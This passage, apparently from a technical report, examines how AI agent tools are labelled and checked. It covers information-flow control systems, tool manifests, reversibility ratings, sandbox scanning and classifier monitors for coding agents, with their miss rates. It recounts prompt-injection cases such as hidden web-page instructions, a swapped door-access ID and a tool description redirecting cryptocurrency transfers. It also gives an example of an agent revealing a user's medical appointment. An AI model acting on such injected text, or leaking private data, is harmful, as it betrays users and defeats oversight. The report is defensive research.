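A large company could easily afford the option in the middle row. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost about $28 million a year, and its 178 staff would be roughly a quarter of the number that US agencies use to check their own classification programmes. Fully certifying every server would cost far more, about €5 billion a year even at Bauer Group's lowest figures.

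Several things could make the real workload smaller. In the random draw, 37.5% of the servers didn't start, and an authority could reject those before anyone looked at a label. One publisher runs more than a thousand servers that mostly share a template, so a reviewer could check many of them together. Language models could also do much of the first reading, as DCIChecker already does for descriptions.

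Counting updates, however, would raise the estimate. Kraishan's census of the registry contained about 3.4 versions per server, so reviewing every version would more than triple the number of reviews, although a small update should take less time than a new server. The estimate also uses net growth, which leaves out new servers that replaced deleted ones, and it projects a full year from only 39 days.

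The alternative is to review only some servers closely, as Anthropic does. Choosing the most useful ones makes sense if the aim is to protect as many users as possible. But an attacker who wants one company's data doesn't need a widely used server, and may prefer an obscure one that no reviewer will select.

### The power to exclude

Whoever awards a label that buyers or platforms require also decides which products they can use. Since July 2002, US agencies have generally had to buy evaluated security products for national security systems. Seven of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey said that products they needed weren't on the list of evaluated products. Some of the missing products may have been insecure, but others may have come from vendors who couldn't afford the evaluation or didn't think the sales would justify it.

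Anthropic excludes servers from its directory for reasons other than inaccurate labels. It doesn't accept tools that transfer money or other financial assets, or that generate images, video or audio with AI models. A server must also use online services that its builder owns or may legitimately pass on, which rules out many volunteers who build connectors for somebody else's product. The rule against money transfers plainly reduces risk, but it is less obvious what risk an image generator poses to a user's files.

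Some features also depend on Verified status. A company whose customers each connect to a different web address can't publish its listing until its server is Verified, and Anthropic decides which servers to review for that status. Builders can email the review team about a problem, but that team works for Anthropic, which made the decision. Government classification decisions, by contrast, can be appealed to a panel drawn from several agencies, though the process is slow.

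For now, a refusal does limited damage. People on paid Claude plans can add an unlisted server by entering its address, and other hosts have their own rules. The builder loses visibility and some users' trust, but the tool still runs. If hosts accepted only tools with the authority's label, a refusal would shut the tool out, and builders would have much more reason to contest every decision.

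## Can mandatory labels work for AI agents?

Classified systems label data and users rather than what programs do, so a host that adopted the military rules would need different information from what MCP's hints provide. It would need labels showing that the user's notes are private and that a web page may come from an attacker. It could then restrict each tool according to the data the agent has handled. Researchers have built several such systems since 2025. They work well against some harms but can't fully replace capability labels.

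### Which harms can these labels express?

Suppose an agent has `search_notes`, `merge_notes`, a web reader and an email tool. A secrecy order ranks data by who may read it, and an integrity order ranks it by how reliable it is.

| Harm | Can secrecy labels stop it? | Can integrity labels stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails private notes to a stranger | Yes, because the stranger isn't an authorised reader | Only if untrusted text could have prompted the email |
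| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent merge two notes | No, because nothing leaves the laptop | Yes, because the decision depends on untrusted text |
| The agent misunderstands the user and merges the wrong notes | No | No |

In the last case, the user may change the notes, the agent is acting for the user, and all the data in the session is trusted and stays where it is. The call is risky only because `merge_notes` moves the originals to the trash, which is a fact about the tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, arguing that such labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not against the model's own mistakes. A host would still need something like `destructiveHint` to determine when to ask for approval.

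### Running search_notes through an information-flow check

The method is called information-flow control, and it has three steps:

1. The system labels each piece of data the agent takes in. The label says whether the data is trusted and who may read it.
2. It passes the labels on. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used, so anything the model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context. It is untrusted if any input was, and only people who could read every input may read it.
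3. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with a rule for that tool and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

If two inputs have reader sets R₁ and R₂, the readers of anything derived from both are R₁ ∩ R₂. A common rule for tools that send data out is to allow the call if the context is trusted or if every recipient is an authorised reader. The first condition lets a user deliberately release private data, as long as no untrusted text could have prompted the release.

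Suppose the user asks the agent to find what the notes say about the Lisbon office, check the current rent on the landlord's website and email a summary to a colleague, Ana. The notes are labelled trusted and readable only by the user.

| Step | Check before the call | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | None | Trusted, anyone may read |
| `search_notes` looks for "Lisbon office" | Passes, because the tool only reads local notes | Trusted, only the user may read |
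| The agent opens the landlord's page | Passes, because the context is still trusted | Untrusted, only the user may read |
| The agent emails the summary to Ana | Fails, because the context is untrusted and Ana isn't a reader | Unchanged |

If the landlord's page had contained hidden instructions to email the notes to an attacker, that email would have failed in the same way, whether or not the model noticed the trick. But here the user wanted the email to Ana sent, and now has to approve it. If the notes had been shared with Ana from the start, the email to her would have passed and one to an attacker would still have failed.

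### FIDES: no successful attacks, but fewer finished tasks

The best-known system of this kind is Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It tries to keep the context clean. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a second, "quarantined" model with no tools of its own extract something from it. In the Lisbon example, the quarantined model could write the summary and the main model could send it without ever reading the landlord's page. (A dishonest page could still put a false rent in the summary.)

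The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The researchers paired each task with every attacker goal from the same environment, hid the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read, and ran everything five times with GPT-4o. With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks switched on, none succeeded against either. (The benchmark's automatic scoring still counted three against FIDES, which the team examined and didn't consider real.)

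The checks were expensive. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks alone stopped the attacks, but they cut the ordinary agent's simple average from 84% to 42%. FIDES, which also hides data in variables, brought the average back up to 50%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Some of the loss will remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

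The zero is also less impressive than it looks. AgentDojo has no security labels, so the team added them, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The untrusted fields were therefore exactly the ones the attacks used. That is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but someone labelling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be.

### CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

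Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates the two models more strictly. One model writes the whole plan from the user's request, and nothing a tool returns can change it, so a web page can't add an email to the plan. But CaMeL can't handle a request like "do whatever is on my to-do list", where the next step depends on what the agent finds. According to Kolluri and colleagues, designs such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, though the GPT-4o results above imply a somewhat larger loss for FIDES.

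A fixed plan still leaves the arguments of each call open to manipulation. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL made the right plan, to read the message and then grant access. But the researchers had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with an attacker's, and the attacker got access to the house. A rule that the ID must come from trusted data would have prevented this. But it would also have blocked the owner's own request, since the ID was in the message, so somebody has to check the ID in such a case.

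### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, think flow labels should be judged by how many tasks an agent can finish without human approval, rather than by how many tasks are lost. Their reason is that an agent without flow labels would, in practice, ask a person to approve every consequential action. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent could finish 24.3% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own system, Prudentia. Prudentia tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

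*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the shell, the command line through which coding agents do much of their work. A short command can start programs that read many files and contact any website, so its effects are hard to predict. Flowsh records which files a command opens, intercepts its network requests, and applies the checks to what it observes. The command's changes to files take effect only if they pass the checks or the user approves them.

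On 17 office-type tasks, Flowsh asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task and completed 88% of the runs. An agent that had to ask about every call it couldn't guarantee was safe asked for 6.7 approvals per completed task and completed 96%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh asked for 0.4 approvals and completed 68%, compared with 9.7 and 78% for the other agent. The team then removed the approver and let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the planted text reached it. None of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, whereas all 51 succeeded against an agent with no restrictions.

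These are large reductions in the number of prompts. But the study assumed an approver that never makes mistakes, so it is still unknown whether real people make better decisions when they get fewer prompts of this kind.

### A mandatory access control system for tools

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a system that comes closer to capability labels. It gives each tool five labels. Three describe the operation's target (local, external or physical), its type (read, write or execute) and its sensitivity. The other two describe the integrity and privacy of what the tool returns. SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between tools and agents, and compares it with a list of forbidden patterns. One policy blocks any write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity once data from an unfiltered external source could have influenced the call.

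None of the attacks in the team's benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But it is less mandatory than a military system. If no policy matches a call, the call runs. When a policy requires asking the user, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception that users of a classified system can't grant themselves.

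### Who assigns the labels?

Microsoft has built FIDES into its Agent Framework, a developer kit, as an experimental feature. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, which suggests ways to continue after a blocked call. That system relies on "contracts" that state what each tool needs, returns and changes.

| System | Who labels the data and tools | What the system assumes about tools |
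|---|---|---|
| FIDES, as tested | The researchers | Their descriptions are trustworthy |
| CaMeL | The people who deploy the agent | They are trustworthy |
| Prudentia | The researchers | They are trustworthy |
| Flowsh | The user's configuration, with a separate program for MCP results | Their descriptions are trustworthy |
| SEAgent | A language model, with a manual check | They come from a trusted supplier |
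| APPA | The people who deploy the agent | Their contracts are accurate |
| Agent Framework | The developer of the agent | Unlabelled ones are trusted and public |

None of the tests included a tool whose builder lied about it. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude "tool poisoning", in which malicious instructions are in the tool's own description. The zero attack rates are good evidence that these systems can contain a malicious web page or email, but they don't show what happens with a malicious server.

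The systems also treat missing labels differently. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the Agent Framework feature treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, and asks whether users would prefer a stricter default. This is the reverse of MCP's pessimistic defaults, and a developer who forgets a label gets no warning. APPA marks the missing part as "Unknown" and lets the agent continue. If a later check depends on that part and nobody has provided a way to determine the label, APPA blocks the call. This seems the better compromise, because a missing label can block a call only when a check depends on it.

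### Would compulsory labels in MCP help?

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct proposal for MCP, which is to replace the optional hints with required tags. Every server would have to declare at least three things: what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A tag could also be "unsure", which might trigger a question to the user.

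Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the other people attending. There is no attacker, and each tool does what it should. The proposed remedy is a rule that all details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it. A component outside the agent would check every call against four lists:

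- flows it must block, such as private details going into an email
- flows it must require, such as notifying everyone after a change
- flows it may allow without asking
- flows that need the user's confirmation

The second list is useful because it covers the order of actions as well as the movement of data. A similar rule could require a backup before every deletion, which no ranking of secrecy or integrity levels can express.

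The researchers modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking logical specifications. Without the rules, Alloy's analyser quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data. With the rules, it found no leaks in any sequence up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is a useful check on the rules, but it relies on every label being correct. If `send_email` had been labelled as read-only, the result would not apply to the real tool.

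Doshi and colleagues expect a company to be able to trust the labels on its own tools, but write that an open market will need "additional mechanisms" to establish trust. They suggest using only trusted vendors, having someone certify labels before use, and perhaps one day checking some labels against the code. Making labels compulsory would ensure that tools have them, but some of the new labels could be careless and false, as with the app stores' privacy forms.

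### Enforcement doesn't make a label true

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that combine flow labels with MCP, and suggests using the existing hints to cover servers for which nobody has written policies. A host could always allow a tool labeled read-only and closed-domain, allow a read-only, open-world tool only if all the arguments are public, and ask the user about destructive tools. These rules depend heavily on builders labeling their tools accurately. The second version of `search_notes` is labeled read-only and closed-domain, so the host would always allow it, even though it sends each query to an outside service.

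Suppose the user opens a confidential memo about a merger and asks the agent to find related notes. The query contains the name of the target company and is correctly labelled as readable only by the user. If `search_notes` were correctly labelled as open-world, the host would stop the call, because the query isn't public. With the false label, the host allows the call and the name leaves the laptop. The check fails because the tool's label is false, even though the data labels are right and the host applies its rule correctly.

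More declarations from the same builder don't solve this. In Microsoft's prototype, a server can also send the host a policy for each of its tools. A builder who would lie in a hint could just as easily write a policy that allows every call.

APPA's more careful check also depends on the tool's contract being accurate. One of its test tools, `share_legal_packet`, reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A system that checked only what the agent had already read would allow this. APPA therefore adds the label of the data that the tool is expected to read, and blocks the call if the recipient may not see that data. But it relies on the contract to identify the ledger. If the contract left the ledger out, the tool would send the email before APPA ran its second check, which covers what the tool returns.

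To make the false label harmless, the system has to control how data can leave the tool. If the user ran `search_notes` as a command inside Flowsh, its network request would go through a program that Flowsh controls, regardless of the label. Even then, the policy might allow the leak. Flowsh's usual policy lets a command contact any site if everything it has read is trusted, on the assumption that the release is then intentional. Flowsh counts the program files a command runs among its inputs, so the company's name would still get out if the configuration marks the server's own code as trusted. Kim and colleagues note that an administrator can remove this exception for trusted contexts, but this would require more approvals.

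A host can't apply any such control to a remote server. It can, however, treat the server's operator as a recipient of every query, and send private data only if the operator is authorised to read it. The host then doesn't need to rely on anything the operator declares about the tool. But the user has to decide which operators to trust with which data, and can't correct a wrong choice after the query is sent.

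Builders can also falsely label the data their servers return. Suppose the user's notes include clippings from web pages, and the server marks all its results as trusted. An instruction hidden in a clipping can then direct the agent as if the user had written it, and controls on outgoing data won't reveal that the label is wrong. The host could safely ignore the labels and treat everything the server returns as untrusted, but then every search of the notes would restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

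### Label creep

Data tends to collect more restrictive labels as it is combined with other labelled data, which is called label creep. This happens especially fast in agents because everything in the model's context usually shares one label. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that under the usual rules, this label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, it can tighten at most six times, after which the context is untrusted and nobody may read any output based on it.

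Microsoft gives the example of an agent that answers a user's email. The user, Alex, has one message from Priya with unpublished sales figures, and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, only Alex is an authorised reader of whatever it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. This rule prevents a leak if the reply mentions sales, but it also makes the agent ask unnecessarily if Marco only wanted to know about lunch.

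In the Flowsh tests, label creep most affected runs that needed both untrusted and private data. With nobody available to approve anything, the agent finished only six of those 27 runs. It finished all 18 runs that needed only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted data with public data. Combining untrusted and private data is also the dangerous case, so much of the loss may be hard to avoid.

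SEAgent slows the creep by clearing the agent's context after each user request and restoring only the earlier items that seem relevant to the next one. APPA can have a temporary copy of the agent read an untrusted page and return an answer in a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and then discard the copy. On 20 simulated corporate tasks, one model completed 88% of its runs with APPA, 56.5% without the temporary copies, and 35% without APPA's suggestions for getting past a block. No attack succeeded in any of the three versions.

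A fixed form keeps instructions out of the answer, but the answer can still be false. Someone who reports a trivial bug can still get the copy to return "critical". Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let whoever deploys the system decide whether to treat such answers as trusted. *SPA* (2026), which checks the labels on a whole plan before running it, is stricter. Its quarantined model's output keeps the labels of whatever the model read, so an agent can't make untrusted text trusted by having it summarised. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) enforces a similar rule through the programming language the agent's code is written in. A helper agent may read untrusted messages and call tools, and it returns its answer with the label attached. The main agent's own label doesn't change until it opens that answer.

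*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses the more radical idea of replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information about each input an output carries. An email about lunch would then carry very little information about the sales figures. This could remove many pointless questions, but a host that acts on estimates will sometimes be wrong. Fixed labels are attractive because they don't depend on guessing how the model used its inputs.

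### Who may lower a label?

As in classified systems, somebody has to be able to declassify data. Agents also need an integrity counterpart to declassification, called endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted.

Prudentia offers endorsement to save the user time. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the whole email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, the agent will carry it out without asking. Prudentia has no equivalent for secrecy, because its designers think the decision to release private data depends too much on the situation and prefer to have the user approve each call.

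APPA limits both kinds of exception by tying an approval to one exact call, including its arguments. The approval changes no labels, and the agent can't reuse it. The approver can be a person, a fixed set of rules or another AI model, within limits set in advance. Using a model saves the most time but brings back the fallible judgement that fixed labels were supposed to replace.

Some declassification happens without anyone deciding to release the data. The common rule allows private data to leave whenever the context is trusted, because no attacker could have prompted the release. In the calendar example, everything the agent read could be the user's own trusted data. FIDES and Flowsh would then let the email about the clinic appointment go out under that rule, but the rule Doshi and colleagues propose would stop it.

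### The case for closed corporate settings

Most of these problems are smaller inside a company that controls its own tools and data. Many of the labels already exist there, since emails have recipients and documents have access lists. In Microsoft's prototype for Teams, the policy looks up the members of a channel and compares them with the people allowed to read the message. The company can write its own tools or choose the vendors, and control the network the tools run on. An employee who labels an internal tool has little to gain by making it look safer than it is, and the employer knows who wrote the label.

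Labels can still be wrong through honest mistakes. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add flow labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server, which mark everything from public repositories as untrusted and everything from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible first approximation, but employees sometimes paste a customer's bug report into a private repository, and the agent would then treat a stranger's text as trusted. Support for these labels in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, is still experimental and covers only some of GitHub's own tools.

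The labels also take work to set up and maintain. To add an ordinary server to Microsoft's gateway, someone has to do three things for each tool: specify the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels from its inputs to its outputs, and write or choose a policy. A server with 14 tools, the average in the registry sample, needs 42 of these items, and someone has to review them when the tools change. Doshi and colleagues recommend building agents for a single purpose, partly because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do. A calendar agent with three tools would need only nine items, which a company could reasonably maintain, but the company would lose much of the benefit if employees could add any server they found on the internet to the agent.

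## What can replace trust in the builder's label?

A company that lets employees add servers from the internet, or a person who installs a notes server at home, needs some reason other than the label to believe that a tool is harmless. The operating system can restrict a program to what its builder declared. An outsider can rate the tool, or run it and watch what it does. The host can also assess the danger of each call separately instead of the danger of the tool in general.

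### Declarations that limit the program

The `pledge` function in the operating system OpenBSD is a simple example of a declaration that the system enforces. According to the manual page *PLEDGE(2)*, a program calls it with a list of the kinds of operation it will need from then on, chosen from about three dozen. `search_notes` could promise only `stdio`, which covers basic work such as using files that are already open, and `rpath`, which covers opening files to read them. If it then tried anything else, the system would usually kill it. A program can give up more operations later but can't get any back.

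Under this scheme, the version of `search_notes` that saves recent searches to disk would crash on its first search if the builder forgot to update the promise. Unlike a false hint, the false declaration causes problems for the builder first, probably before release.

However, a program makes its own promises, so a dishonest builder can promise everything or never call `pledge`. The function also accepts a second list, which applies to any program that the caller starts. A host could use this list to start every server under limits the host chooses, and the server couldn't loosen them.

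Android goes a step further by separating what an app needs from how risky that is. The developer lists the app's permissions in a file called the manifest, but Android assigns each one a protection level, so a developer can't declare that their own use of the microphone is harmless. Android grants "normal" permissions automatically at installation, while "dangerous" ones, such as access to contacts or location, trigger a prompt when the app is running. An attempt to use a protected feature that isn't in the manifest typically fails with an error, according to Android's *Elements of Applications*.

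The same developers fill in Google's Data Safety form, where Arkalakis and colleagues found discrepancies in 81% of the apps they tested. Developers can't understate their permissions in the same way, because features would break without them. They can still ask for too many, since an unnecessary permission does them little harm. Permissions also control what data an app can access, not how it uses that data. An app that may read the user's location and use the network can send the location anywhere, and the Data Safety form was meant to cover such sharing.

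MCP has no equivalent of the phone's operating system. As *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out, each server has to implement its own authorisation checks, and some have none.

### AgentBound's manifests for MCP servers

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, add such a layer for servers that run on the user's own computer. It works as follows:

1. The server comes with a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting the network.
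2. When the server first runs, the user turns these into concrete permissions by approving a particular folder or web address.
3. The server starts inside a container, an isolated environment with no privileges except the ones the user approved.

An AI model can read the server's code and produce five drafts of the manifest, which a second model merges. The builder doesn't have to write the manifest or change the code. Based on the team's reported costs, each manifest costs roughly 17 cents to produce.

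The team posted 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers for checking and reports an accuracy of 80.9%, based on developers accepting 17 of the 21 manifests they ruled on. Four more were still under discussion, and 71 developers never replied. With so few verdicts, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical.

In a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%), but only 28 of the 48 were identical to the handwritten ones. The percentage is inflated because most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities, so a blank manifest would have matched perhaps 80% of the entries. It is more reassuring that 23 of the 29 mismatches were missing capabilities, which break a feature and so get noticed. The other six were unnecessary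 capabilities, which nobody would notice.

The container delayed server startup by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds and added less than a millisecond to each operation. Both delays are trivial next to the time a language model takes to respond. The larger burden is probably on users' attention, because AgentBound prompts them again whenever a server needs a different folder.

Bühler and colleagues also ran malicious servers in the container. When a maps server secretly switched to an attacker's web address, the container blocked the connection. It couldn't stop a time server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because no program exceeded its permissions. The malicious update to `postmark-mcp` would probably have got through for the same reason. An email server has to contact the email service, and a blind copy normally goes out through that service along with the original.

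Another weakness is that a manifest covers a whole server. If `search_notes` and `merge_notes` are on the same server, the container has to allow writing so that `merge_notes` can work, which lets `search_notes` write too. A builder who wanted an enforceable read-only tool would have to put it on its own server.

### Rating tools by whether a call can be undone

Outsiders can also publish their own ratings of tools. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published ratings of 536 tools on 20 servers. Their scale, Reversibility Classes, is based on whether someone can undo a successful call.

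| Class | What recovery takes | Tools in the draft | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | 333 | Run |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | 31 | Run, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a limited, known cost | 18 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
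| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | 115 | Never run without explicit authorisation |

A call counts as restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the caller can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. `merge_notes` could qualify if the trash keeps the originals intact. Sending an email is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, whereas the word "destructive" leaves it unclear how to classify that call.

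The registry's ratings differed from the builders' hints for 118 of the 481 tools the researchers could compare. They first had to translate the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, non-destructive closed-domain tools became R1, and destructive closed-domain tools became R3.

Much of the disagreement comes from this translation. In 81 of the 118 cases, the hints translated to R4 and the registry rating was milder, because the translation puts every open-world tool that isn't read-only in R4, the worst class. All 13 comparable R2 tools also had to differ, since no combination of hints translates to R2. The hints were stricter than the registry in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. The ten tools marked read-only that the registry rates irreversible deserve a closer look, but nobody has established whether the hint or the registry is correct for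 them.

The registry's own ratings are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. In a review of 150 tools, one of the two authors gave 148 ratings, and only 75 of them (51%) matched the draft. Of the rest, 67 were higher and six were lower.

That isn't an error rate either, because the reviewer's ratings weren't an independent standard. For 139 of the 148, the reviewer approved an AI model's suggestions in batches, and at least one suggestion was wrong because the model had missed a tool's option to write a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so these two classes made up a third of the sample but only 9% of the registry.

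Still, the two comparisons show that independent labellers can disagree. The draft put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, while the reviewer put only two there. The labels differed partly over who might see a change before someone reverses it. Incidental notifications don't count in the registry, so an edit that automatically alerts a few colleagues can count as restorable. A reviewer who counts those alerts as disclosure would choose a higher class. An outside labeller has less reason to lie than the builder but needs equally precise definitions.

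Outside labellers also need evidence. The reviewer declined to rate two tools from the payment company Stripe because there wasn't enough information about how they worked.

Even a well-informed rating can depend on circumstances. `git_commit`, which records changes to a software project, is R1 in the draft because a standard command reverses it. When the researchers tried this during an unfinished merge, the command restored the files but not the record of the merge. In all eight cases they tested, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased whatever somebody else had written after the copy was saved. A user who undoes `merge_notes` could lose later additions to the merged note in the same way.

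### What 2,158 recorded runs add

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks to see where different rules would have paused the agent to ask for approval. An attack had succeeded in 47 of the runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
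| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| The registry's session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read something, the session guard treats any call that can send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because the address can carry stolen data. All 11 additional catches over a simple read/write rule came from applying this to web visits. The gain therefore came from tracking what had happened in the session, much as information-flow systems do, rather than from finer labels for tools. The finer labels also didn't reduce the number of prompts.

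The replay used runs of only one model, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can't show whether users would have refused the actions or what the agents would have done next.

The registry's maintainers pay for all this, and 536 tools is a tiny share of the 98,291 that the July census found on remote servers alone. A program like DCIChecker, which Shi and colleagues used to compare descriptions with code, could draft many more ratings. Each rating would also need a hash that ties it to the version someone examined.

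### Running the tool and watching

Another option is to observe what a tool does and ignore what anyone says about it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, now called SandScope, that compares a server's apparent capabilities with its behaviour. It infers the capabilities from the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. It then plants recognisable values in the server's settings, a file and the call arguments, runs some of the tools, and looks for those values in the results. It also records signs of network use.

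Of 91 popular repositories that the team tried to run, only 35 worked well enough for a basic scan. SandScope could test 33 of these in more depth:

| Network use | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Apparent from the metadata and observed | 5 |
| Apparent from the metadata only | 14 |
| Observed only | 4 |
| Neither | 10 |

The four in the third row are the possible false-safe cases. One had a desktop configuration tool that tried to contact an outside host, though its metadata didn't suggest any network access. SandScope may have misread some of the metadata, so the four cases may not all be misstatements. The comparison doesn't test `openWorldHint` directly, but a researcher could use the same method to test it.

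The 14 in the second row can't be counted as false alarms, because the tests may not have triggered the network access. Many tools need an account or realistic data before they do anything. SandScope also avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing or running things, so it provides little evidence about whether a tool labelled non-destructive destroys data. Somebody could test that in a disposable copy of the user's files.

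More testing would help, but it can't prove that an effect never occurs. Suppose a tool leaks a share *q* of its queries at random. The chance that *n* test queries all look clean is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. So 300 clean searches are decent evidence that the tool leaks no more than one query in a hundred. For someone who searches 20 times a day, that rate could still mean a leak every five days.

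Even this assumes that the leak is random and that test queries resemble real ones. A server that leaks only queries containing the word "merger", or that starts leaking next month, could pass any number of tests. Clean runs therefore can't confirm `openWorldHint: false`, although a single observed connection would disprove it.

The observer also has to monitor the right activity. In a trial on 30 small programs with known behaviour, SandScope found 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms. It missed two programs that contacted an attacker's server without mentioning it in their output, which network-level monitoring should have caught. Tan and colleagues report a median of about three seconds per basic scan, so testing takes little time, apart from the work of getting the other 56 servers to run.

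### Judging the call instead of the tool

The host can also check the arguments of each call. For example, a rule could let `merge_notes` run without a prompt whenever the option to keep the originals is on.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend that a rule recognise a narrow form known to be safe instead of searching for dangerous words. A rule also can't judge everything a permitted call carries. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) notes that permission for a single call doesn't protect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination.

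Users tend to write rules that are too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. A Python script can do almost anything, so such a rule hardly restricts the agent.

Developers of coding agents now use a second AI model to judge the agent's actions. Anthropic calls this "auto mode" in its coding agent Claude Code, and by November 2026 interactive sessions started in it by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project run immediately, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each call,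 then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. In OpenAI's Codex, the second model reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox.

Both companies have published how often their classifiers miss something they should stop:

| Test | Missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
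| Anthropic, dangerous commands planted in a study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

(OpenAI's last figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It rises to 9.8% if destructive deletions and data tampering count too, though OpenAI considers most of those misses minor.)

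The 17% figure is the most realistic of these but also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

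False alarms are rare. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls, and a blocked agent can often find another way to do the task. In a sample of requests that users had approved, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of those it received. This measures how rarely the reviewer blocks requests users would approve more than how well it stops unsafe ones.

### Are people any better?

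These miss rates are too high for a reliable safeguard, but the usual alternative is review by a tired person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much stronger evidence of fatigue than Yan's 18-action experiment could provide. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

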